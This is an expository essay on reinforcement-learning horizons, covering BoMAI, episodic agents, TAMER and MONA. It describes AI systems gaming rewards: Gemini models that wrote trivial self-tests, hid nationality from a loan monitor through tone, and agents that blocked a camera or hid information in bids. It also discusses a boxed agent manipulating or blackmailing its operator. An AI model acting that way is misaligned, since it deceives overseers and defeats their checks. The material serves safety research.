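An agent can keep exploring without committing to a long sequence of actions if it chooses each action at random. In the environment where 29 "downs" in a row may unlock a reward, it could choose "down" at step t with probability t^(−1/29), independently each time. The chance of a full run starting at step t is about 1/t. These chances add up to infinity, so with probability 1 the agent completes infinitely many runs. Yet the probability of "down" tends to zero, so the agent's expected loss over its horizon does too, even when measured in the middle of a run. Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility proof does not apply because it assumes a deterministic policy.

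The probability falls so slowly that it is still 62% at age one million and reaches 1% only after 10^58 steps. The rule also depends on a fixed run length. If the run length grew at least as fast as the logarithm of the agent's age, the agent would complete only finitely many runs, though a cleverer rule might do better.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent In General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq, an agent that approaches the optimal value with probability 1 in every computable environment, including stochastic ones. It was previously unknown whether any policy could do this. The theorem assumes a bounded horizon, the same condition that prevents a Bayesian agent from learning all ergodic MDPs.

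In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau defines an agent that tries only to explore its world as well as possible, not to gain reward, and proves that it is strongly optimal for a class of horizon functions. The good enough effect does not arise because exploration never competes with reward, but the agent has no reason to do anything useful with what it learns.

### Fixed horizons in recent agents

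AIQI, the bounded-horizon agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, directly predicts how much reward it will collect over a fixed number of steps after each possible action. It takes the action with the highest predicted reward, except at a small constant rate, when it acts at random. The proof that it comes within any chosen ε of the optimum assumes that its hypotheses include the true distribution of its own future rewards.

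For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the theorem requires a prediction horizon of 917 steps and at most one random action in 10,000 steps. For γ = 0.999, it requires 11,508 steps and at most one random action in 100,000. The exploration rate has to fall as the horizon grows because the small losses from random actions add up over more steps. If the horizon grew without limit, no constant rate would be low enough for this proof. In the experiments, a computable version of AIQI looked ahead only 2 steps in a simplified poker game, 4 in rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, and 12 in a small grid world.

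The same paper proves a similar result for Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them, if it also takes random actions at a constant rate. These random actions replace strong assumptions made in an earlier proof.

Unlike AIQI, AIXI can learn from a history that another policy produced, if the history contains enough information. Suppose a task pays 1 if the agent chooses action 1 at every step of an episode, 0 if it starts with action 1 and then deviates, and 0.2 if it starts with anything else. If the earlier policy completed only a tenth of the episodes it began with action 1, AIQI values that opening at 0.1 and avoids it. AIQI has learned how well the earlier policy carried out the plan, which is little evidence of how well it could do so itself.

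The table compares the results for geometric discounting, for the weights e^(−√t)/√t, and for quadratic weights:

| Result | Constant horizon | Horizon grows like √t | Horizon grows like t |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Bayesian agent learns every ergodic MDP, whatever its prior | No | Yes | Yes |
| A Bayesian agent learns every computable environment | No | No | No |
| Some deterministic policy is strongly optimal in every computable environment | No | No | No |
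| Some deterministic policy is weakly optimal in every computable environment | Yes | Yes, BayesExp | No |
| Thompson sampling is optimal in mean | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inq is strongly optimal | Yes | Not covered | Not covered |
| AIQI comes within ε of the optimum | Yes | Not covered | Not covered |

### The worker who never takes a holiday

All of these results assume that the discount weights have a finite sum. Hutter gives the example of a worker who gets l days of holiday after √l consecutive days of work. With no discounting and no last day, this worker never stops working, even though there is nothing to explore.

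A worker that discounts future reward stops postponing its holiday. With γ = 0.99 and one step per day, its best plan is to repeat a cycle of 11 days of work and 121 days off forever, which puts it on holiday about 92% of the time. With quadratic weights, the stretches of work lengthen as the worker ages. At age 10,000 days it works for about 85 days and then takes some 7,200 off, and at age one million days it works for about 850 and takes some 720,000 off. The share of its life spent on holiday approaches 100%. On any given day, the worker with the infinite horizon could plan a longer holiday than either of these workers, but it keeps postponing the holiday, so its average reward is zero.

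## Dividing long work into short episodes

A designer who wants a short horizon but has long projects can run the agent in episodes. The agent maximises reward over m steps, then starts a new episode of the same length. Each episode works like a short fixed lifetime, so the agent accepts only shorter setups as the end approaches, but it doesn't postpone forever, which an agent with a moving window can do. In the cash-in example, an agent with two-step episodes waits one step and takes the 2/3.

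Nothing after the last step has any weight, so someone or something else has to connect the pieces of a longer project.

### How BoMAI works

BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, is a universal agent that works in episodes. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) introduced it in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* because they expect an agent like AIXI to seize control of its own reward if it finds a way. They extended the work in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021).

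BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints a short text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the computer ends the episode before the door opens and gives a reward of 0 for each remaining step. The next episode starts when an operator is back in the room and the door has locked.

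At step j of episode i, BoMAI's objective is the expected reward for the rest of that episode:

V = E[r_(i,j) + r_(i,j+1) + … + r_(i,m−1)],

where the steps run from 0 to m − 1. Unlike AIXI, it doesn't plan with a mixture. At the start of each episode it picks the single most probable world-model, given everything it has seen in all earlier episodes, and follows the best policy for that model. Knowledge therefore carries over from one episode to the next, but the objective does not. What BoMAI learns about chemistry in episode 3 is still available in episode 300, yet in episode 3 it gives no weight to the reward it could earn in episode 300.

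A Bayesian agent with a bounded horizon may never explore, and an agent that explores everything may walk into a trap. BoMAI avoids both problems by asking for help. In an exploratory episode, a human mentor (a different person from the operator) chooses every action. The probability of such an episode is

p = min(1, η · IG),

where η is a constant and IG is the expected information gain, meaning how much BoMAI expects the episode to change its beliefs about the world and about the mentor's policy. In the forum thread on an early version, Cohen (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, explained that an agent choosing its own exploratory policies would try every computable policy until it died.

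### What the theorems guarantee

BoMAI needs the mentor less and less. Cohen and colleagues prove that if p is the probability that the mentor controls an episode, the sum of p² over all episodes has a finite expected value, because BoMAI starts with a finite amount of uncertainty and each exploratory episode reduces it. The mentor may still be needed indefinitely. If p were i^(−0.6) in episode i, the sum of squares would be finite, but the mentor would control about 630 of the first million episodes and infinitely many after that. Cohen and colleagues suggest dismissing the mentor once BoMAI performs well enough, which gives up the guarantee of further improvement.

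The main performance theorem is that, with probability 1, BoMAI's expected reward within an episode eventually falls at most ε short of the mentor's, for any ε > 0. The authors expect BoMAI to do far better than the mentor because it learns all it can from its observations, but they present this as speculation.

Both results assume that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among BoMAI's candidates, and that its prior has finite entropy. The first assumption makes BoMAI computationally intractable, because one candidate has to simulate the whole world.

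The safety theorem concerns whether BoMAI seeks power outside the room. Nothing BoMAI does can affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then the operator has entered all the rewards for the episode. Outside power therefore can't increase the current episode's reward. But BoMAI has to believe this, and its experience may not be enough to establish it. One world-model might treat reward as the number the operator types, and another as the number stored in the computer's memory, which someone could alter after the episode. The two models make the same predictions as long as nobody tampers with the memory.

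To favour the harmless model, Cohen and colleagues penalise the memory a world-model uses during an episode. A model can use unlimited storage between episodes but only ℓ cells during one, and each of those cells multiplies its prior weight by a constant β below 1. A model that follows events outside the room during an episode should need more cells than one that leaves the outside world frozen until the door opens. They assume this is true of every sufficiently accurate model that links an episode's reward to the outside effects of that episode's actions. They prove that, as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1.

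The evidence for the memory assumption is weak. The authors compared ten control tasks from a public leaderboard and found that successful agents generally had wider neural networks when the task had more state variables. But the networks for two walking tasks with 24 variables each had widths of 400 and 1,600, so width depends on a task's difficulty as well as its number of variables. The authors offer the comparison only to show that the assumption is testable.

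A small β lowers the weight of the true model as well as the others, and the paper's bound on the mentor's involvement is inversely proportional to the true model's weight. With β = 0.1, a true model that needs 1,000 cells starts with about 10^(−1000) of the weight it would have had without the penalty (before rescaling), which makes the bound far too large to be useful in practice.

The theorem also does not bound how long BoMAI takes to become unambitious. For the period before then, Cohen and colleagues argue that BoMAI would quickly learn that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This seems plausible, but they do not prove it.

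### Which tasks fit in the room

The 2020 paper claims that BoMAI would keep accomplishing "whatever task we wanted". Cohen had already conceded in the forum thread that this was a bit sloppy. An operator has to be able to assign a reward for the task without leaving the room. Writing an argument, a proof or a piece of code qualifies if the operator can judge it on the spot. If an automatic test exists, it can replace the operator. A one-year field trial does not qualify, even with a longer time limit, because the room stays sealed and no result could come in.

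Wei Dai, a commenter in the thread, gave an example of a short task that fails too. Suppose the operator describes symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the correct answer is yes, giving it makes the operator leave. In a 100-step episode, BoMAI might earn 1 for the correct answer and then nothing, whereas a reassuring "no" followed by conversation at 0.2 per step would earn about 20. Dai suggested letting the operator enter one total reward for the episode, which removes the incentive to keep the operator in the room. Cohen agreed that this would work.

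Even with a single reward, BoMAI's answers may be false. Cohen and colleagues concede that it has an incentive to be convincing, and that it will be correct only to the extent that the operator can recognise correct answers. In the forum thread, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered this the main obstacle to competitiveness, because someone who relied on answers that merely look good would soon fall behind people with less restricted AI advisers. Another commenter argued that BoMAI would never solve a problem harder than manipulating its operator. Cohen accepted the point but expected manipulation to be difficult, and proposed adding a monitor who could cancel the episode's rewards.

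The authors' general answer is that deception inside the room is not catastrophic, so people can keep adjusting the setup. If a proposal proves faulty, a better-informed team can return, hear a new one, and use the next episode to ask for the best argument against it. This should help, but BoMAI also selects the counterargument for its persuasiveness, so that needs checking too. With three plausible replies at each of eight rounds, there are 6,561 lines of argument to follow. In one of the paper's variants, two competing agents in the room search for flaws in each other's arguments.

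Another variant replaces reward with the operator's success at forecasting. At the end of the episode, the operator states a probability for some future event, and the agent tries to maximise the expected logarithm of the probability given to what happens. If the event occurs, a forecast of 0.9 scores about −0.11 and one of 0.5 about −0.69. The agent predicts the outcome as if its actions could not change it, so it has reason to inform the operator but not to rig the event. The agent can use a short episode to help the operator forecast the distant future, but it still isn't trying to make that future go well.

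The authors take blackmail more seriously, where BoMAI could demand a high reward by threatening harm outside the room. They argue that the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing in the outside world afterwards. That would also waste any useful work the episode had produced.

### Episodic learning as a model of advanced AI

BoMAI is a theoretical construction, but some researchers have proposed thinking of advanced AI in general as an episodic learner. In *Problem: safe AI from episodic RL*, Christiano calls such a learner competitive with a fixed policy if, for every sequence of episodes, its total reward is almost as large as the policy would have earned in those episodes. The learner is "human-level" if it is competitive with a particular human. Christiano considers this ability almost no assumption at all, since any system that does well across many real environments could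 presumably do well at episodic tasks. But he calls the assumption that the learner treats each episode independently apparently optimistic.

In a forum discussion of the model, one commenter objected that an episodic learner can't take long-term consequences into account. The model's defender replied that short episodes supply enough training examples for statistical guarantees, whereas there are far too few completed long-term plans to learn from. The objector then proposed treating each horizon as an episode, without resetting the world between them. The learner follows one policy and, with γ = 0.99, has a 1% chance of switching to another after each step. A policy then runs for 100 steps on average, and its expected undiscounted reward during the run equals its expected discounted reward. The defender pointed out that testing a policy for a whole horizon uses up most of the time the agent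 cares about. Both agreed that such a guarantee was too weak, because a useful agent has to perform well within its first horizon.

Joe Carlsmith describes the shortage of data in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training. To train a model to maximise a company's profit over a year, developers could let it act, wait a year, reward it and repeat, but they wouldn't have time for many repetitions. Running copies in parallel would provide more data, but even the first results would take a year. Carlsmith thinks this may push developers to combine trained models into a system without training the whole system directly on its long-term results. Whatever arranges the models then has to provide the long-term direction.

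### A project of ten episodes

Suppose a project takes 1,000 steps, divided into ten episodes of 100. The first three episodes are groundwork, such as building and calibrating a test rig, and a judge who sees only one episode's result gives each of them 0. Once the groundwork is finished, each later episode can earn 1 per step. In any episode, the agent can instead write routine reports, which earn 0.5 per step.

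An agent that plans over all 1,000 steps does the groundwork because it yields 700 units, while writing reports yields 500. In the first episode, groundwork yields 0 units and reports yield 50, so an episodic agent writes reports. It faces the same choice in every later episode, so it never starts the groundwork. As with a moving window, lowering the reward for reports wouldn't help.

BoMAI could do this and still match the mentor by the standard of its own theorem. A mentor who carried out the whole project would earn 700 units, and BoMAI would earn 500. But the theorem compares the two one episode at a time, starting from BoMAI's own history. Nobody has built the rig in that history, so the mentor could earn at most 50 in the next episode, the same as BoMAI. Christiano's definition has the same limitation if the sequence of episodes is fixed in advance, because the human then gets no credit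 for making later episodes better.

The mentor might do the groundwork during three exploratory episodes, and BoMAI would then use the rig. Otherwise, someone has to organise the project so that the agent's best action in each episode also advances the project.

People carry the results forward. A manager can write a specification for the rig and have the judge give a reward of 1 per step for meeting it, regardless of the rig's value on its own. The agent will then build the rig, but the manager must know before the first episode that the project needs it and what it has to do. BoMAI remembers everything it saw on its screen, so less is lost between episodes than with a new contractor each time. But it has no reason to collect information for later episodes. If recording failed calibrations for five steps in episode 3 would save twenty steps in episode 4, BoMAI won't record them unless the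 specification requires it.

**Each episode delivers a component.** If each component can be tested separately, the judge needs to know little about the whole project. Whoever divides the work and designs the tests must supply the foresight. If ten components pass their tests and each independently has a 95% chance of fitting with the rest, the probability that all ten fit is about 60%. At 99% each, it is about 90%. The agent also ignores trade-offs between components in different episodes. Suppose one design earns 90 units in episode 2 but limits episode 7 to 60, while another earns 80 and allows 90. The agent picks the first design and loses 20 units overall. A test that included the requirements of episode 7 would correct this, but its designer would have to foresee them.

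This approach suits work with stable interfaces, such as a software library with a detailed test suite. It works poorly for research, because researchers often have to build some of the parts before they know what the parts should be.

**The agent writes a long plan and others carry it out.** A 100-step episode can produce a plan for 1,000 steps or for fifty years. BoMAI's world-model may predict quite accurately how the plan would turn out, so here the agent can supply much of the foresight itself. However, it uses those predictions only to the extent that they affect the judge's rating. Suppose an honest plan with three unproductive episodes would get a rating of 0.6, while a plan that promises early results but will fail halfway would get 0.8. The agent submits the second plan even if it foresees the failure, because its reward depends on the rating and not on whether the project succeeds.

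Cohen suggested a scheme of this kind in the forum thread. A cancer researcher would ask BoMAI for a research proposal, test it outside, and return better informed if it failed. Over many rounds, the researcher would become harder to convince with a bad proposal. This is reasonable when a test takes a month and a failure does little harm, but if each test takes ten years, a researcher can complete only about four in a career.

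The people who carry out a plan also lack the reasoning behind it. If each of the ten stages can go well or badly, a complete plan needs instructions for up to 1,023 situations, one for the first stage and one for every possible sequence of earlier results at each later stage. With a shorter plan, people must improvise or return for advice in the situations it omits. If they return after stage 3, BoMAI is not committed to its earlier plan. It will recommend finishing the groundwork only if the judge now rates that advice above advice to start over.

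## Rewarding each step with a human's estimate of long-run value

In the ten-episode project, a judge who scores each episode only by its own result gives groundwork zero, so the agent writes reports in every episode. The judge could instead score each episode by the best total the whole project can still reach. If the agent starts with groundwork, that total is 700 units. If it spends the first episode on reports, it produces 50 units and can do the groundwork in the next three episodes, which leaves six productive episodes and a best total of 650. An agent that maximises only its score for the current episode therefore does the groundwork.

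Researchers usually call the human who judges each step an overseer. The overseer rewards a step immediately for the benefits they expect it to have far in the future, and the agent maximises the reward for its current step.

### Why a one-step agent can act like a far-sighted one

The ideal score is the optimal action value Q*(h, a), which is the value of taking action a after history h and acting optimally from then on. With geometric discounting it is

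Q*(h, a) = E[(1 − γ) r + γ V*(h′)],

where r is the next reward, h′ is the history after the next percept, and V*(h′) is the best achievable value from there. The factor 1 − γ keeps values between 0 and 1.

A far-sighted agent that knows its environment takes the action with the highest Q* at every step. An agent that receives Q*(h, a) as its immediate reward, and gives no weight to anything later, takes the same action, ties aside. Here γ describes how far the overseer looks ahead, while the agent's own horizon is a single step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, prove this equivalence for MDPs. (The title is short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.)

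An agent with γ = 0.99 refuses the 69-step setup that would raise its reward from 0.5 to 1. An overseer with γ = 0.999 scores starting the setup now as 0.9333 and working one more step first as 0.9329, so an agent that maximizes only its immediate score starts the setup.

The overseer can reward gathering information in the same way. If she uses γ = 0.999, a one-step agent that follows her scores will run the earlier test, which has a 50% chance of revealing a better option, even if it takes 117 steps. A Bayesian agent with γ = 0.99 will run the test only if it takes at most 11 steps.

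Because no human knows the optimal values of most actions, an overseer might more realistically score an action by how well things would go if she took over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if she estimates this correctly, the agent does at least as well as she would alone. They describe this as one step of improvement over the overseer, whereas perfect imitation would be zero steps.

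That guarantee can be weak. Suppose the overseer would abandon the 69-step setup and go back to the job. She then scores starting the setup at 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.4995 and working at 0.5, so the agent keeps working. The setup is worth starting only if someone finishes it, and she calculates her scores as if nobody will.

### What small errors cost

Suppose the overseer's estimates of Q* are wrong by at most δ. If the agent picks action b when a is best, the overseer must have scored b at least as high as a. The overseer may have overrated b by up to δ and underrated a by up to δ, so b's true value is at most 2δ below a's.

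This is the loss from one wrong choice if the agent acts optimally afterwards. But the agent may go wrong at the next step too. Let L be the largest loss from any situation. Then L is at most 2δ for the present choice plus γL for everything after it:

L ≤ 2δ + γL, and therefore L ≤ 2δ/(1 − γ).

*An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) proves this for finite MDPs, building on an earlier result by Dimitri Bertsekas. The estimates and the loss only have to be in the same units. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, the bound is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

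Errors this small can do that much damage. Suppose a 36-step setup would raise the agent's reward from 0.5 to 1, and the overseer uses γ = 0.99. Starting now is worth 0.6964, and working one more step before starting is worth 0.6944. An overseer who underrates the start by 0.001 and overrates the delay by 0.001 scores the delay slightly higher, so the agent works one more step. The same two scores recur at every step, so the agent never starts. It gets a value of 0.5 instead of 0.6964, a loss of 0.196.

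The overseer may know that starting is far better than never starting, but she has to correctly compare starting now with starting one step later, and the difference between those two is tiny.

The loss is so large because the overseer repeats the same error at every step. If her errors were independent from step to step and she ranked the two actions correctly only one time in ten, the agent would start after an average delay of nine steps and lose about 0.016. She may also correct a mistake once it has changed the situation. For example, when an agent is booking a restaurant table, an inattentive overseer might approve a click on the menu link. Once the agent lands on the wrong page, she can approve going back.

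Some errors are harmless. If an overseer overrates every action in a situation by the same amount, the ranking of the actions stays the same, so the agent chooses as before.

A more patient overseer needs to make more accurate estimates. To keep the bound at 0.1, her estimates must be accurate to 0.0005 at γ = 0.99 and to 0.00005 at γ = 0.999. Reducing γ makes this easier, but it also makes discounted value a less demanding measure. Singh and Yee warn that with a low discount factor, a policy that never reaches a goal may lose only a little discounted value compared with one that does. At γ = 0.99, for example, a reward of 1 per step that begins 1,000 steps from now is worth 0.00004 today, so an overseer who ignores it completely makes almost no error by this measure.

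### Strategies the overseer cannot recognise

The agent can still use abilities the overseer lacks. It can consider a thousand possible actions when she would think of three, and it can act much faster than she could. But every action it takes must look good to her at the time.

Suppose a project has ten stages and produces nothing of value until the end. The overseer can see from the fourth stage onward that it will work, but the first three look like a waste of time to her. A far-sighted agent that understands the project completes it. A one-step agent may predict the outcome just as well, but it never begins, because its score depends on the overseer's prediction and not on its own. Making the agent more intelligent doesn't help unless it can also explain the project to her.

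Letting the agent explain its plans makes sense because people can often recognise a good plan that they could not have found. But it also gives the agent a reason to be persuasive, as with BoMAI's proposals. Farquhar and colleagues permit explanations but note that they can make this kind of failure more likely.

Their example of a strategy that would probably be lost is Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first thought it was a blunder. An overseer who scored moves by how promising they looked would have been very unlikely to reward it. AlphaGo could learn such moves because the rules of Go determine who has won, whether or not anyone understands why.

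A somewhat longer horizon can make up for a gap in the overseer's understanding. Farquhar and colleagues describe an intermediate design in which the agent counts the environment's rewards for M steps and adds the overseer's estimate for the state it reaches. In the ten-stage project, an agent that looks three stages ahead would reach the point where the overseer recognises the plan's value. But looking further ahead can also earn less. In one of their small examples, an agent with a one-step horizon earns 91 in total, while one with a two-step horizon earns −91.

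### TAMER and approval-directed agents

People have trained simple agents this way since at least 2009, when *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A trainer watches the agent on a screen and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. The agent learns to predict these responses and takes the action with the highest predicted approval.

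A TAMER agent doesn't add up future approval, because the trainer is supposed to have considered an action's long-term effects. This makes learning much easier. An ordinary reinforcement learner that receives a late reward has to work out which of its many earlier actions earned it, whereas a TAMER agent gets feedback within moments of acting. In fast tasks, Knox and Stone spread the credit from each of the trainer's key presses over the agent's recent actions and assume that nobody can respond in less than 0.2 seconds.

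They tested the method on Tetris with nine trainers. By the third game, the agents cleared 65.89 lines on average. In their own trials, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm reached only about 30 lines after hundreds of games. In earlier work, however, methods that search directly for good policies averaged 348,895 and 586,103 lines after thousands of games. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they did not think they could improve the agent further. The agent's model of the trainer was also very simple, so the trainers' judgement may not be the only reason the scores stayed low.

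The advantage was smaller in Mountain Car, in which a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Agents taught by nineteen trainers did better, on average, than an ordinary learner tuned for performance over 20 episodes for the first five episodes, and about equally well after that.

A longer horizon can undermine this kind of training. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) found that performance on tasks with a goal fell sharply as the discount factor γ approached 1. Trainers tend to give more positive than negative feedback, so an agent that adds up future feedback may prefer to keep collecting it rather than reach the goal and end the episode.

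Suppose a trainer gives a reward of 1 for each step towards the goal and −0.5 for each step away from it. With γ = 0.99, walking back and forth forever is worth about 25, while walking 19 steps straight to the goal is worth about 17. A one-step agent compares 1 with −0.5 and walks to the goal. In Knox and Stone's grid world, 86.6% of the trainers created such loops, which the article calls positive circuits.

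The one-step agent avoids this problem, but its trainer has to micromanage it. When Knox and Stone changed the task so that reaching the goal sent the agent back to the start without ending the sequence of rewards, agents with γ = 0.99 learned it. They also found evidence that these agents could learn where the goal was, rather than only the exact route to it. If someone blocks that route, an agent that knows where the goal is can find another without the new feedback a one-step agent would need.

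In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed a similar rule for much more capable systems. An approval-directed agent estimates how highly a person would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arbital's later essay *Abstract approval-direction* contrasts this design with an agent that maximises a utility function.

Christiano argued that such an agent would fail more gracefully than one with a badly chosen goal. If an apathetic overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent behaves carelessly too, but it doesn't work hard towards the wrong end. But the quality of its decisions depends on whichever is less capable, the agent or the overseer. In chess, for example, it plays the moves that the overseer thinks are good. To address this, Christiano proposed starting with a simple agent and a human overseer, then making both more capable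 together.

He also explained why overseers should not just approve the best action and reject the rest. Suppose an agent can cross a bridge or take a slightly longer, safe road. It thinks there is a 1% chance the bridge will collapse, and believes the overseer knows whether it will. If she gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, the agent expects a score of 0.99 for crossing, so it crosses. If she scores consequences instead, she might give 0 for a collapse, 1 for a safe crossing and 0.995 for the longer road. The agent still expects 0.99 for crossing, so it takes the longer road.

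### MONA's objective and baseline

Farquhar and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, turned this idea into a training method for future AI systems with superhuman abilities, and tested it on simple tasks. In state s_i, a MONA agent takes the action

π(s_i) = arg max_a [r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)].

The instantaneous reward is r^I, and the non-myopic approval r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. In the first episode of the ten-episode project, reports have r^I = 50 and r^A = 600, while groundwork has r^I = 0 and r^A = 700.

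The team mainly wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an unwanted strategy that takes at least two steps. For example, an agent might weaken a test at one step and exploit the weakness at the next. They prove that a MONA agent has no instrumental incentive to control later states and rewards, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has an incentive to control all of them. The MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the approval for its current action.

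The experiments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on two tasks for the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each task has two steps, and both methods used the same reward for each step. Unlike MONA, ordinary reinforcement learning also credits the first step with the second step's reward, so the comparison isolates the effect of MONA's shorter horizon.

### Two tasks for a language model

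In the coding task, the model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes a program. A second language model scores the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The program's reward is the share of the model's own tests it passes, minus a small penalty for length. Farquhar and colleagues used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and trained ten models with each method. They told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve.

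After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training had learned to cheat. On a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. Later it wrote programs that always returned the same constant. The MONA models earned less of the reward measured in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests. They wrote more varied tests and, for the sorting problem, a program that sorted the list.

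MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. For example, the model could write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people can detect and prevent such cheating more easily than a strategy spread over several steps.

The loan task tests whether a model will hide information from a monitor. The model summarises a loan application, then accepts or rejects it based only on the summary. The monitor penalises any mention of the applicant's nationality. In the artificial data, nationality predicts the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time. The model gets 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so the best average score without nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

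Over five runs, the MONA models scored about 0.4, and the models with ordinary training scored well above that. Neither group triggered the monitor to any meaningful extent. But when the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary models' scores fell sharply. Those models had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for Welsh applicants than for English ones, and then to base their decisions on the tone of the description. The MONA models' decisions did not depend on nationality.

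Approval itself contributed little to the loan result. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the outcome was much the same. They suggest that the model tended not to mention nationality even before training. The benefit came mainly from not rewarding the model's summary based on the later decision.

They also tried an auction game with two bidding agents and got no clear result. They had expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes explored such arrangements, even hiding information in their bids, but ended up bidding to their limits, as they did under MONA.

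### A longer task in a grid world

Camera Dropbox is a grid world in which approval has to guide the agent over many steps. The agent is supposed to push only one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole. Each box adds 1 to the reward, and each step subtracts 0.01. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the step penalties total at most 0.5, and pushing in the second box always increases the total reward.

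Farquhar and colleagues calculated the best policy for a corrected reward that subtracts 1 for every box after the first, then used the value of each state under that policy as its approval score. With these scores, an agent with a one-step horizon pushed in a single box. Agents that looked further ahead learned to block the camera.

They next added random noise to the scores to imitate a poor overseer. The noisier the scores, the further ahead the agent had to look to do the task well. This is unsurprising, because moving away from the goal instead of towards it adds two steps and lowers the value by only 0.02, while the noise had a standard deviation of up to 0.9. Even with a lot of noise, there was still a horizon at which the agent performed well without blocking the camera.

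Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task. But very noisy approval can be worse than none, since an agent that received it blocked the camera more often than the agent without approval.

A version that trained a neural network gave the same main result. When the researchers started from a network that always blocked the camera, MONA trained it out of this habit in about as many steps as a new network needed to learn the intended behaviour. MONA can therefore remove the trick after an agent has learned it, as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

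The researchers also made the trick harder by requiring up to three boxes to block the camera. The harder it was, the further the agent could look ahead without learning it. To choose a safe horizon this way, a designer would need to know how complicated the worst trick is, and designers usually don't know that.

These experiments give good evidence that a short horizon can remove unwanted strategies, but much less evidence about whether human approval can restore long-term ability. The language-model tasks last only two steps, and the approval in Camera Dropbox came from a program that had already solved the task. Nobody could calculate approval scores that way in a real project lasting thousands of steps.

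In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA on then-current systems. They expected it to achieve less measured reward than ordinary training, and thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They intended MONA for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate.

### How the overseer arrives at a score

The results depend on how much the approval reflects what actually happens after the agent acts. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct it, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

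| How the overseer sets the score | Which actions earn approval |
|---|---|
| She predicts how she would finish the task herself | Actions that fit a plan she could carry out |
| She predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Actions whose use she can see, even if she could not finish the plan |
| She asks a prediction market or a research team | Actions that the experts expect to succeed, for good or bad reasons |
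| She finishes the task herself, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result | Also actions that nudge her into completing an unwanted strategy |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Almost everything that ordinary training rewards, except tricks that fail in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | Everything that ordinary training rewards |

They expect that in many cases the overseer should use their own prediction of an action's usefulness. A more powerful predictor allows a wider range of strategies but can introduce new problems. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice that the summary's tone reveals nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the traders rated it highly.

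In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues made approval depend on outcomes. They had a fixed copy of the language model make a decision from each loan summary, and used the result as approval for the summary. The agent being trained still had a one-step horizon, but it soon learned to convey nationality through tone again. The fixed model responded to tone, so the agent did not need to coordinate with its own later decision.

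An overseer who sees no outcomes, though, may keep approving actions that only look good. Some researchers have proposed showing overseers simulated outcomes to reduce sycophancy, in which a language model tells people what they want to hear. A model can do this in a single step, so MONA doesn't address it. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to keep outcomes out of the approval and reduce sycophancy in other ways, such as giving overseers better tools for judging answers.

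A person can't score every action in a long training run, so a model would have to learn to predict her scores. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the grid-world experiment and extends it to learned approval. It treats how to construct that approval as an open problem, because as approval depends more on outcomes, MONA eventually becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

Learned approval also has errors, and an agent that picks the highest-scoring action will tend to pick one whose score is too high. If 1,000 actions are equally good and the model's errors are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01, the chosen action's score will be about 0.032 too high on average. This is harmless when the actions are equally good, but if the chosen action is slightly worse than the rest, an agent that faces the same choice at every step will make the same mistake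 every time.

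## Whether long-run estimates bring long-horizon incentives back

A one-step agent that maximises an overseer's long-run scores can act exactly like a far-sighted agent. This is useful when a task needs a long setup. But a far-sighted agent also has reasons to gather money, influence and computing power, and to stop people from switching it off. A one-step agent that maximises long-run scores might regain those incentives too.

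Whether they do depends on which of three horizons one means:

- The objective's horizon is how far ahead the agent counts reward when it chooses an action.
- The behaviour's horizon is the length of the plans that its actions add up to.
- The process's horizon is how far ahead the people or programs look that set the scores or decide which agents to keep.

The horizon of an agent's objective can differ widely from the horizon of the plan its actions serve. An agent with a one-step objective can carry out a ten-year plan if someone else scores each step by how well it advances that plan.

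### The agent's own objective

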